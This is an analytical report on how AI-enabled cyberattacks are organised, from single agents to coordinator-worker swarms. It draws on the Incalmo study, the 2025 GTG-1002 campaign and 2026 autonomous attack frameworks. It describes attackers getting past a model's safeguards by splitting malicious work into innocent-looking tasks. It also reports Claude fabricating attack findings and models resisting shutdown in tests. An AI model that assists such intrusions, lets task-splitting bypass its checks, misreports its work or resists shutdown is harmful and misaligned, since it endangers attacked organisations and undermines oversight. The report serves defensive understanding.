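# Central and distributed control in AI-enabled attacks: whether one AI system would run many connected systems

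## What counts as one AI system

An AI-enabled attack is an attack on computers, or on the people and machines that depend on them, in which an AI model does part of the work. The model may look for weaknesses, write code or messages, or choose the next step. Attackers can have one model direct many tools, have a coordinator divide the job among several agents, or have agents work side by side and share messages. Some programs spread with nobody directing them. How an attack is organised affects how far it can get and where a defender can interrupt it.

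The tools used in an attack, such as a network scanner, a mailbox and a payment system, are separate programs, usually from different makers, and each works without the others. An attack also needs a way to carry results from one tool to the next, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A person can do this by hand, or it can be done by a short script or by an AI model that reads each result and decides what to do with it. "One AI controls everything" could describe several of these arrangements, which differ greatly in how much information any one program has and how much it decides.

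### Basic terms

A *model* is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Weights are files, so whoever holds them can run many copies at once. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it works from) and its own task. An *agent* is an instance running in a loop that lets it choose actions, use tools and read the results. A *tool* is any program or service that an agent can call.

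The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system with the same parts in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. Without scaffolding, a model produces only text. NIST says larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them.

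A *coordinator* divides the work, assigns it and keeps track of the results. *Worker agents* carry out the assigned parts. A coordinator can be an agent, a person or a program with no AI in it.

A *threat model* is a description of who might attack, with what means, against what, and by what route. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains the material for one. The attackers were a group that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a set of software tools. They targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number. Their route was a framework they built to pass the work to Claude in small pieces.

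Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, though the company can see only the use of its own models. People chose the targets, so describing the attacks in a threat model only as "an AI attacked thirty organisations" would leave out their role.

### How one agent reaches many tools

Without a shared format, a developer would have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool. A connector standard removes most of that work. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard with three kinds of component. A *server* offers one or more tools, such as searching a database or sending a message. The *host* is the application that runs the agent, and it creates a separate *client* to connect to each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and each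 tool's name, description and required inputs are added to the model's context. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the result is added to the context, where the model can use it to choose the next call.

This design keeps the tools separate. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and relays anything that passes between servers. The version released in July 2026 went further and removed sessions, so each request is self-contained. If a server has to keep a shopping basket open between calls, it returns an identifier, which the model sends back with the next call. MCP therefore partly answers the newcomer's question, since the tools are separate but the record that connects them is kept in one place.

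Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance on tools, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not require applications to allow this. The protocol is widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, though downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are running.

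### Four senses of "a single system"

"A single AI system" may mean one set of weights, one running instance, one coordinator, or one operator or goal. A simple chatbot often counts as one system under all of these definitions, but a larger system can count as one under some and several under others.

**One set of weights.** A thousand people can use the same model on the same afternoon for unrelated tasks. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as a context window together with the user who started it. It considers different instances causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as one user's bank account. The thousand instances have identical weights, but nothing coordinates them, and none has information about what the others are doing.

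A single product name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The earlier GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sent each request to one or the other. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, argues that this way of presenting the product deliberately blurs what "model" means.

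**One running instance.** Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish between physical and virtual instances. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. Successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can serve many conversations in parallel. Switching off a single server might therefore briefly interrupt dozens of unrelated tasks without ending any of them.

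If a router changes the model partway through a conversation, it is unclear whether the conversation still counts as one unit. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread, which would survive such a change. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one virtual instance per model. They are asking where a mind might be located. A security team can leave that question open, but it must decide what a log entry or an access permission refers to. The virtual instance is the more useful unit for that purpose, because the context and the task stay with the conversation when the hardware changes. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), a proposal for managing agents' access rights, treats a copied agent as a new instance with its own identifier, because its memory and history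 diverge from the original's after copying.

Suppose a programmer writes a simple script that sends a question to five models from five companies and adds each answer to the next request. This setup has five sets of weights and at least five instances, but the script is the only coordinator, and it has no intelligence of its own. Stopping the script ends the joint task, while the five models keep serving other users.

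**One operator or goal.** Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, show how hard this last kind of counting can be. In their invented story, set in 2030, a householder lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. The householder gave one instruction, several companies' models carried it out, and some of the AI agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues then ask how many AI actors the story contains.

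They divide the problem into "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into groups that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame for both. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, they behave as one agent with two bodies. Both cases have two bodies, so counting bodies cannot show how many agents there are. By the same reasoning, neither can counting weights or instances.

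Whether copies of one model share goals is an open question. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Some models resisted being shut down, and they resisted more when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interest to their copies. The evidence is thin because the result depends on one passage added to a prompt, and the models may have been responding to its dramatic wording.

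An operator's goal and an agent's goal can also differ, because an agent works out for itself what an instruction requires. The distinction matters not only for liability but also for the dispute over whether the most dangerous AI would be one agent or many separate services.

### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact way to describe which agents communicate with each other. It defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the list of links along which they communicate, and Ω is the policy that coordinates their work. Changing C and Ω while keeping the same agents produces different arrangements. Four of these cover most of the attacks and defences relevant to this report.

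- **A single agent with tools.** A contains one member. All the perceiving, planning and acting happens in one loop under one instance, however many tools it calls.
- **A coordinator with workers.** C contains a link between the coordinator and each worker, and no links between workers.
- **Peers that exchange messages.** C contains links between the agents themselves, in the full case between every pair, and no agent has authority over the rest.
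- **Parts with no contact.** C is empty. The closest design in Kim and colleagues' work, which they call "independent", is slightly more connected, because a final step collects the agents' separate answers and joins them together.

Real systems mix these designs. Kim and colleagues also test a hybrid, in which workers report to a coordinator and exchange some messages directly with each other. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists two more designs, a hierarchy, in which coordinators oversee other coordinators, and a shared message pool, in which agents post to a common space and read from it at any time. A message pool is a peer design because no coordinator assigns the work. Separate agents coordinated without an assigned leader in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The word *swarm* covers any large group of agents, with or without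 a coordinator, that influence one another's work through messages or a shared environment.

An arrangement is *centralised* if decisions and information pass through one point, and *decentralised* if they are spread among the parts. One can be centralised without the other. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of the work. In a message pool, all the information may sit on one server while every agent decides for itself what to do with it. Removing the server would cut the agents off from one another but would not remove a leader, since they have none.

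### Tight and loose coupling

*Coupling* describes how quickly and surely a change or failure in one part affects the others, which the list of links does not show. If a payment system pays every invoice as soon as the mail system receives it, the two systems are tightly coupled, and a false invoice leads to a lost payment within seconds. If a clerk compares invoices with orders every Friday before they are paid, the systems are loosely coupled, and a false invoice may take days to be paid or may not be paid at all.

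Coupling can vary while the arrangement stays the same. A coordinator that reads its workers' reports once a day is loosely coupled to them, even though every decision passes through it. Two agents that never exchange a message can still be tightly coupled through something they both use. If both draw on one bank account and the first empties it, the second agent's next payment fails. Chan and colleagues allow for this exception when they call instances independent.

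### A company with five connected systems

An invented company, used here as an example, depends on five systems. *Mail* carries its correspondence and receives the password-reset messages for the other four. *Files* holds contracts, staff records and suppliers' bank details. *Code* stores the company's own software and installs updates to it. *Payments* sends money using the bank details in *Files*. *Building controls* run the doors, heating and ventilation, and send their alarms through *Mail*. The example includes building controls because NIST's questions about agent security cover machinery and internet-connected devices as well as source code and login systems.

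The company wants AI agents to operate all five, and it could set them up under any of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access to the systems | How information passes between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | One agent has access to all five | It stays within one agent's context |
| Coordinator with workers | Five workers have access to one system each; the coordinator has no direct access but gives every worker its tasks | Through the coordinator |
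| Peers that exchange messages | Five agents have access to one system each | Directly, from any agent to any other |
| Parts with no contact | Five agents have access to one system each | The agents have no channel; staff carry what is needed |

The links between the systems are the same in every row. In the fourth arrangement the agents have no contact, but the systems they operate are not fully separate, because password resets still arrive by mail. The choice of model is also independent of the arrangement. The company could run all its agents on one set of weights or buy each from a different developer.

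An attacker can also choose central or distributed control, whichever the company uses. A single agent could attack five systems in turn, even if those systems' own agents never communicate, or a group of peer agents could all target the one assistant that has access to everything.

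## How one coordinator runs many tools in an attack

Suppose an attacker wants the contracts in the invented company's *Files* system and has a network scanner, a program that tries passwords, and a program that copies data. None of these tools can choose which of the others should run next. A coordinator has to split "get the contracts" into smaller tasks, give each one to a tool or a worker agent, and use the results to decide how to continue. This work consists of six jobs, several of which need no AI.

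| Job | Takes in | Puts out | Simplest thing that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the goal | The goal and a list of available tools | Tasks small enough for one worker | A person who writes a plan once |
| Choose the next step | The results so far | The next task | A fixed sequence |
| Keep the shared record | Every worker's results | The facts that a given task needs | A database |
| Assign workers | Tasks, and each worker's tools and access | A task with its background, sent to one worker | A queue |
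| Handle failures | An error, an empty reply or silence | A retry, a change of method or a decision to give up | A rule such as "try three times" |
| Refer decisions to a person | A finding and a proposed action | Approval or refusal | A list of actions that need approval |

### Where each job breaks

If the coordinator divides the goal into pieces that are too large, each worker has to do its own planning, but with pieces that are too small, the coordinator has to manage hundreds of steps and can lose track of what they are for. The division also determines how much information each worker has. A worker that receives only a list of addresses to scan cannot recognise when its findings would help another worker, so the coordinator has to make that connection.

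The coordinator has to change its plan when a result is disappointing. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had a language model plan attacks on test networks, so that defenders could find gaps in their own networks. They modelled one test network on the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. The model chose to break into one web server, which was a dead end. It then tried another, found passwords stored there and used them to reach the databases. Older AI systems often chose badly. In the best one the researchers tested, between 47 and 90 percent of the tasks were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the language model used and the network.

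The length of a model's context limits the shared record. Many agents add the output of every command to the context, which fills up with details that no longer matter. In one of the tests, an agent ran 108 commands and ended with a context of 54,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. Singer and colleagues think that contexts this long make it hard for a model to keep to a plan. Keeping the record in a database solves the problem of size, but the database can still contain false entries. If a worker invents a password, every later task that depends on it will fail, and the cause will be several steps earlier.

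Assigning workers is mostly a matter of keeping track of tasks, and it fails when the coordinator doesn't check the record. In one trial, a small model, Haiku 3.5, had workers break into the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes. Workers can also interfere with each other, for example if one changes a password that another is using.

A simple rule can handle a dropped connection, but other failures need a diagnosis. For example, a scan may return nothing because a machine has no weaknesses, or because a firewall blocks scans from that location. Incalmo failed on three networks that required scans from both inside and outside, and Singer and colleagues suspect the model did not account for how the results can differ between the two. This kind of mistake hurts the attack more than an obvious error, because the coordinator rules out an open route and everything beyond it.

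Referring decisions to a person slows the attack to the speed at which that person answers. It is also a weaker check than it seems, because the person usually judges from a summary that the model wrote, where an invented finding looks the same as a real one.

If one program does all six jobs, it is also a single point of failure. If it fails, workers that finish their tasks get no new ones. A copy of the record makes recovery much easier, because a replacement coordinator can start from it without repeating the work.

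### Why separating planning from execution helped

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) used a team of agents to exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Early hacking systems relied on a single agent to explore the target, plan the attack and carry it out. The paper identified this as a weakness because language models of the time did poorly when they had to handle all three tasks together.

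In Incalmo, Singer and colleagues limited one model almost entirely to planning. The planner chooses from five broad tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs with no language model then turn each task into commands. A database stores what they find, and a search program works out possible routes through the network. The planner can query both, so it gets short answers without keeping all the raw output in its context.

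The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They compared it with the strongest earlier system, a single agent that wrote its own commands and worked from instructions an expert had helped to write. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts per network, each up to 75 minutes long. A system succeeded on a network if it reached at least one important machine or file in any of the five attempts, which is a generous measure. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the single agent on 3. On stricter measures, Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and obtained every important asset on 9.

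To find out which part of the design was responsible, Singer and colleagues removed parts one at a time on ten of the networks. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, the system never succeeded with any of ten planning models. Badly written commands are an unlikely explanation, because the actions were ready-made. The models seem to have been unable to assemble a long attack from such small pieces. Removing the planner's access to the database and the route search did less harm, with the system succeeding on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model.

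The choice of planner mattered less than Incalmo's design. Each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, and small models using Incalmo did better than large ones working alone. The ordinary programs also mattered more than the choice of planner. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of these programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 on three networks, the system failed on all three. It succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines.

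The test networks had no defenders, and all their flaws were already public. The scores also describe models from 2024 and 2025. In 2026 attackers used models to write and run working attack code against real organisations. Incalmo had taken this kind of work away from its models because they did it unreliably. The argument about context is likely to hold for longer than the scores, because even a much better model has to find the important line among thousands. Researchers have separately measured whether a team of agents still does better than one strong agent.

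### Which jobs need a capable model

Attackers ran many tools together long before language models existed. In the Equifax theft, people divided the goal into smaller tasks and chose each step. They broke into two web servers through a publicly known flaw, found passwords on one of them and copied data from 48 databases.

A fixed program can coordinate an attack if the target is predictable. Someone who wants to test a million addresses for one known weakness can write the steps once and let the program run. Fixed programs work much less well on an unfamiliar network. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an established attack-simulation tool with no language model and a library of more than 1,000 actions. It made little progress on the ten networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running from. Caldera had no good way to select the actions that suited the situation.

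Judgement is therefore most useful for breaking down an unfamiliar goal, interpreting an unclear result and diagnosing a failure that nobody foresaw. Keeping the record and assigning workers need hardly any. Even choosing the next step is partly mechanical. Incalmo's route search tries every possibility, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines. Only some results need judgement to check. A program can test a password by trying it, but deciding whether a stolen document has any value takes a person or a capable model.

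The model making the decisions can change during an attack. Cybersecurity Dive describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that built an automated attack pipeline with a tool for switching between models, including Claude, Gemini and Codex. The pipeline and its record remain at the centre of such an operation even when the model is replaced, so closing the group's account with one AI company would inconvenience the group without ending the operation.

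### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people, software and Claude shared the coordinator's jobs. People entered the targets. The software then had Claude survey several of them in parallel, with a separate context for each. Claude sub-agents received single tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, checking stolen passwords and other credentials, or extracting data. The operators, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

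Anthropic's report describes Claude's role in the framework in two ways. It first calls Claude the orchestration system, which broke the attacks into tasks, and then an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the state of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined results from many sessions. Both can be true if Claude divided the attacks into tasks while an ordinary program managed their sequence and recorded progress. Anthropic does not say how much of the coordination was done by the model and how much by ordinary code. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives the central role in its entry on the campaign to human operators, who used Claude Code agents and other tools to automate their operations.

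Most of the tools were free, widely available security programs. The group mainly programmed the connections between these tools and Claude, using Model Context Protocol servers, so most of what it built was the coordinator.

Claude also wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. With these files, a campaign could resume after an interruption, and one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Such files can therefore remain useful after the instance that wrote them has ended and the operator who started the work has left.

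People kept three decisions for themselves: whether to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of copying a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, so across the two examples the operators spent about 1 to 17 percent as much time as the AI.

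Anthropic inferred its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work from the number and speed of requests and from patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. But the share of work is a poor measure of who was in control. A human approval takes a few minutes and adds almost nothing to the human share, yet the attack was designed not to continue without it.

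Anthropic did not explain why most of the roughly 30 attempted break-ins failed, but it did report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

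The campaign ended because the framework depended on a model that the attackers did not run themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign's sustained activity in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic could not tell whether the group carried on with another company's models.

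### The cases of 2026

Google's reports over the following year describe attackers handing more of the coordination to software. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered a credential theft from the second quarter of that year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that Google's security firm Mandiant traced the theft to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to others.

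Much of the control in this operation lay in written playbooks, which divided the work and set the usual order of steps in advance. The agents managed the scanning without an operator and fixed problems as they came up, including failures that the playbooks did not cover. ITPro does not report which model the attacker used, how many agents there were or whether one of them directed the others. The operation's traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's cloud systems, but depending on those systems also meant that the victim could have shut down the whole framework at once.

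Google did not count this as a fully autonomous attack. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that the September edition reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on the ready-made frameworks that attackers had begun to use, including ARTEX, a system of agents for testing networks.

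CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, has the largest reported team of agents among these cases. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes what the security company TrendAI found on an attacker's exposed server. The platform divided the work among 44 agents, from first surveying a target to stealing data and writing a final report. In a short period in October 2026, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The number of organisations the attacker broke into is not public.

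Each of the 19 had a report in the same format with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this as a sign that the platform ran a structured process, since an operator's own notes would have been less uniform. The platform's workflow therefore seems to have controlled at least the routine work. The models behind the agents are unknown. The Hacker News does not say whether one agent led the others, how many ran at once or which decisions a person approved. "Forty-four agents" may mean 44 specialised roles that took turns.

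TrendAI examined the servers of two other attackers at the same time. In both cases people were in charge, though they could have used an automated coordinator. One attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool writing during a 24-day campaign. The other, an experienced operator, ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

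The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described growing use of autonomous multi-agent frameworks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that a system Google named exploit_agent links several agents with both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines. The system monitors widely used web software. When a vendor publishes a patch, it compares the old code with the new, infers which flaw the patch repairs, drafts an attack on that flaw and carries it out automatically. Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first attack in which no person took part at any stage.

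The steps appear to run in a fixed order, with models making the judgements within each step. New patches determine what the system does next, so it has little need for a central planner. This is an inference from the press accounts, since neither Riley nor Otto says whether one agent directs the rest. People still built the system and supplied its access keys, and a Russian comment in its configuration file marks where to enter them. Google did not name a group or a state. Data on the same server suggested that victims included French media, entertainment and education websites, but Riley and Otto give no number of victims or success rate.

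The attackers moved faster without an approval step, but they were less stealthy. Agents that act without restraint leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. GTG-1002, by contrast, waited a few minutes for a person's approval at its most sensitive moments. A spy who wants to stay in a network for months has good reason to accept that delay, but an attacker who wants to reach many websites before their owners patch them may not.

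Other attackers automated only part of an intrusion. Riley reports that one attacker used CAIRN, an open-source framework with several agents, during an attack on the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia. In cases like these, the AI coordinator runs one stage, and the attacker may manage the rest by hand.

By late 2026 models could do some of the hardest steps in an attack quickly, though not reliably. Security researchers used language models to produce working attacks on two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, within a day of the flaws becoming public. Three days later a campaign that probably relied on language models began hitting hundreds of organisations, and the attackers gained administrator control of one victim's network within minutes of gaining a foothold. Results were much poorer in October,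 when vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. A coordinator that can test each attempt automatically can tolerate many such failures.

National agencies were reporting similar attacks by November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, the first in the country. Four succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption. The victims came forward voluntarily, so the success rate may not be typical. An organisation that blocked an attack may never have noticed the AI or had a reason to report it.

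Nobody has said publicly who carried out the Swiss attacks or which tools they used. The Swiss agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of the kind of system involved. It said that such agents can run many attacks in parallel and change their methods when defences respond, but this does not show whether a model, a fixed workflow or a person had overall control. Italy's incident-response team reported cases it had observed itself, in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, working in parallel without human input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing or default passwords and credentials left in published code.

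## When coordination helps and what it costs

Adding an agent to an attack is easy because it only means running another copy of a model. Whether the extra agent helps depends on how the parts of the job rely on one another. The two simplest cases are a search, in which any one success is enough, and a chain, in which every step has to work, and most intrusions contain some of each.

### Searches and chains

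In an independent search, no attempt depends on the result of another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one program, a search of 300 programs has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The agents need a list of programs at the start and a place to leave their results, but no coordinator. If each attempt takes ten minutes, 300 agents can finish the search in ten minutes, compared with 50 hours for a single agent.

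If each of k dependent steps has a chance p of working, the chance that the whole chain works is p^k. An intruder in the invented company might have to get into *Mail*, use a password-reset message to open *Files*, find a supplier's bank details there, and so on, for ten steps in all. If each step works 80 percent of the time, the chance that all ten work is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Allowing three tries at each step raises each step's chance to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 percent, and the chance for all ten to about 92 percent.

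Retries help this much only if the attacker keeps a record of which step failed and saves what the earlier steps produced. An attacker who resumes at the failed step needs an average of 12.5 attempts at single steps to finish the chain, compared with about 42 for one who starts over after every failure. A plain file can hold the record, as it did for GTG-1002.

Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but copies of one model often make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. If 300 attempts at a search amount to only 50 different ones, the chance of success falls from 95 percent to about 40 percent. Retries have the same weakness, because an agent that misreads an error message once may well misread it again.

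### What coordination costs

Agents that work together have to exchange messages, which take time to read and fill their context. If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 links for five agents and 990 for 45. A coordinator needs only one link per worker. But each worker then has to summarize its findings for the coordinator, and the summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter.

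Anthropic measured how much worse groups decide when no member has all the facts. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, the group's majority was right in only 17 to 36 percent of trials. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, were right in about 85 percent.

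Duplicated effort is another problem. Identical models are especially prone to it, and they also crowd shared resources. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Communication also spreads mistakes, and a false report does more harm in a chain, where each step depends on the one before, than in a search. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

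Workers may also have to wait for the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator takes ten seconds to read a report and assign the next task, and each task takes a worker ten minutes. It can then keep about 60 workers busy. With 300 workers, each would work for ten minutes and then wait about 40 minutes for its next task. The attacker can avoid this by adding coordinators or by letting workers pick tasks from a list, but both make it harder to keep the work consistent.

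### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the Google-led study whose definitions appeared earlier, measured these gains and losses. Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, so the more tokens a team used for messages, the fewer it had left for thinking.

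The table shows the single agent's success rate on three of the task sets and each team's change relative to it. The last column shows the average number of reasoning rounds per task across all six sets.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Repairing software | Rounds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | +57% | −70% | −15% | 11.4 |
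| Peers that exchange messages | +75% | −42% | −5% | 26.1 |
| Coordinator with workers | +81% | −50% | −3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | −2% | 44.3 |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short series of steps done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, which took no time, and another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

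Averaged over all six task sets, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than the single agent, so the number of agents alone is a poor predictor of performance. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This threshold is uncertain. The effect was no longer statistically significant in their model after they corrected for the small number of task sets, and on a set of office tasks the peer teams did 6 percent better than a single agent that already solved 63 percent.

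The study also estimates that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times, but these figures describe the extra computing work caused by failures between agents. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. A coordinator still reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone forgot an earlier fact in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with about 8 percent when a coordinator combined the reports.

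One of the six task sets resembles hacking more than the others because it consists of system administration, security and machine-learning jobs at a command line. On these jobs, teams with a coordinator did 19 percent worse than a single agent, and independent agents did about 2 percent better. But each combination was tested on only 20 of the jobs, so the individual scores could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

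Coordination did better in a comparison on security tasks. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 25 challenges from a 2021 hacking contest. It compared a single agent with a team whose five roles were collecting evidence, forming hypotheses, choosing a plan, running the tools and checking the results. With the same budget and tools, the team solved more challenges and its results varied less. The gains were larger on challenges that required combining several steps into one attack.

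This seems to contradict the Minecraft result, since both involve chains. The difference may lie in what the teams kept between steps. In Qi and colleagues' design, only the checking role could write to the permanent record, and it stored a finding only after testing it. The team could therefore try again without repeating old mistakes. In the calculation above, retries raised the odds from 11 to 92 percent under that same condition. The Minecraft tasks needed so few steps that a single agent could keep track of them.

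### Sharing discoveries during a search

Agents can search without coordinating, but they may still benefit from using one another's discoveries to decide where to look. Anthropic tested this by asking 45 agents to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

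With the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half the swarm's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

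So sharing did not clearly make the search cheaper, but it did change what the agents found. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger swarm missed. The swarm's agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to where they expected to find the most. Anthropic predicts that such teams will eventually do better than uncoordinated search. For now, someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both approaches.

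*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) found a larger benefit. Its agents had no set roles and shared notes through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents solved as many puzzles as about four times that number of independent agents. The advantage grew with the size of the team, though even the communicating teams solved no more than 8 percent of the puzzles. In another test, agents tried to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 and the best human solution was 2,461.

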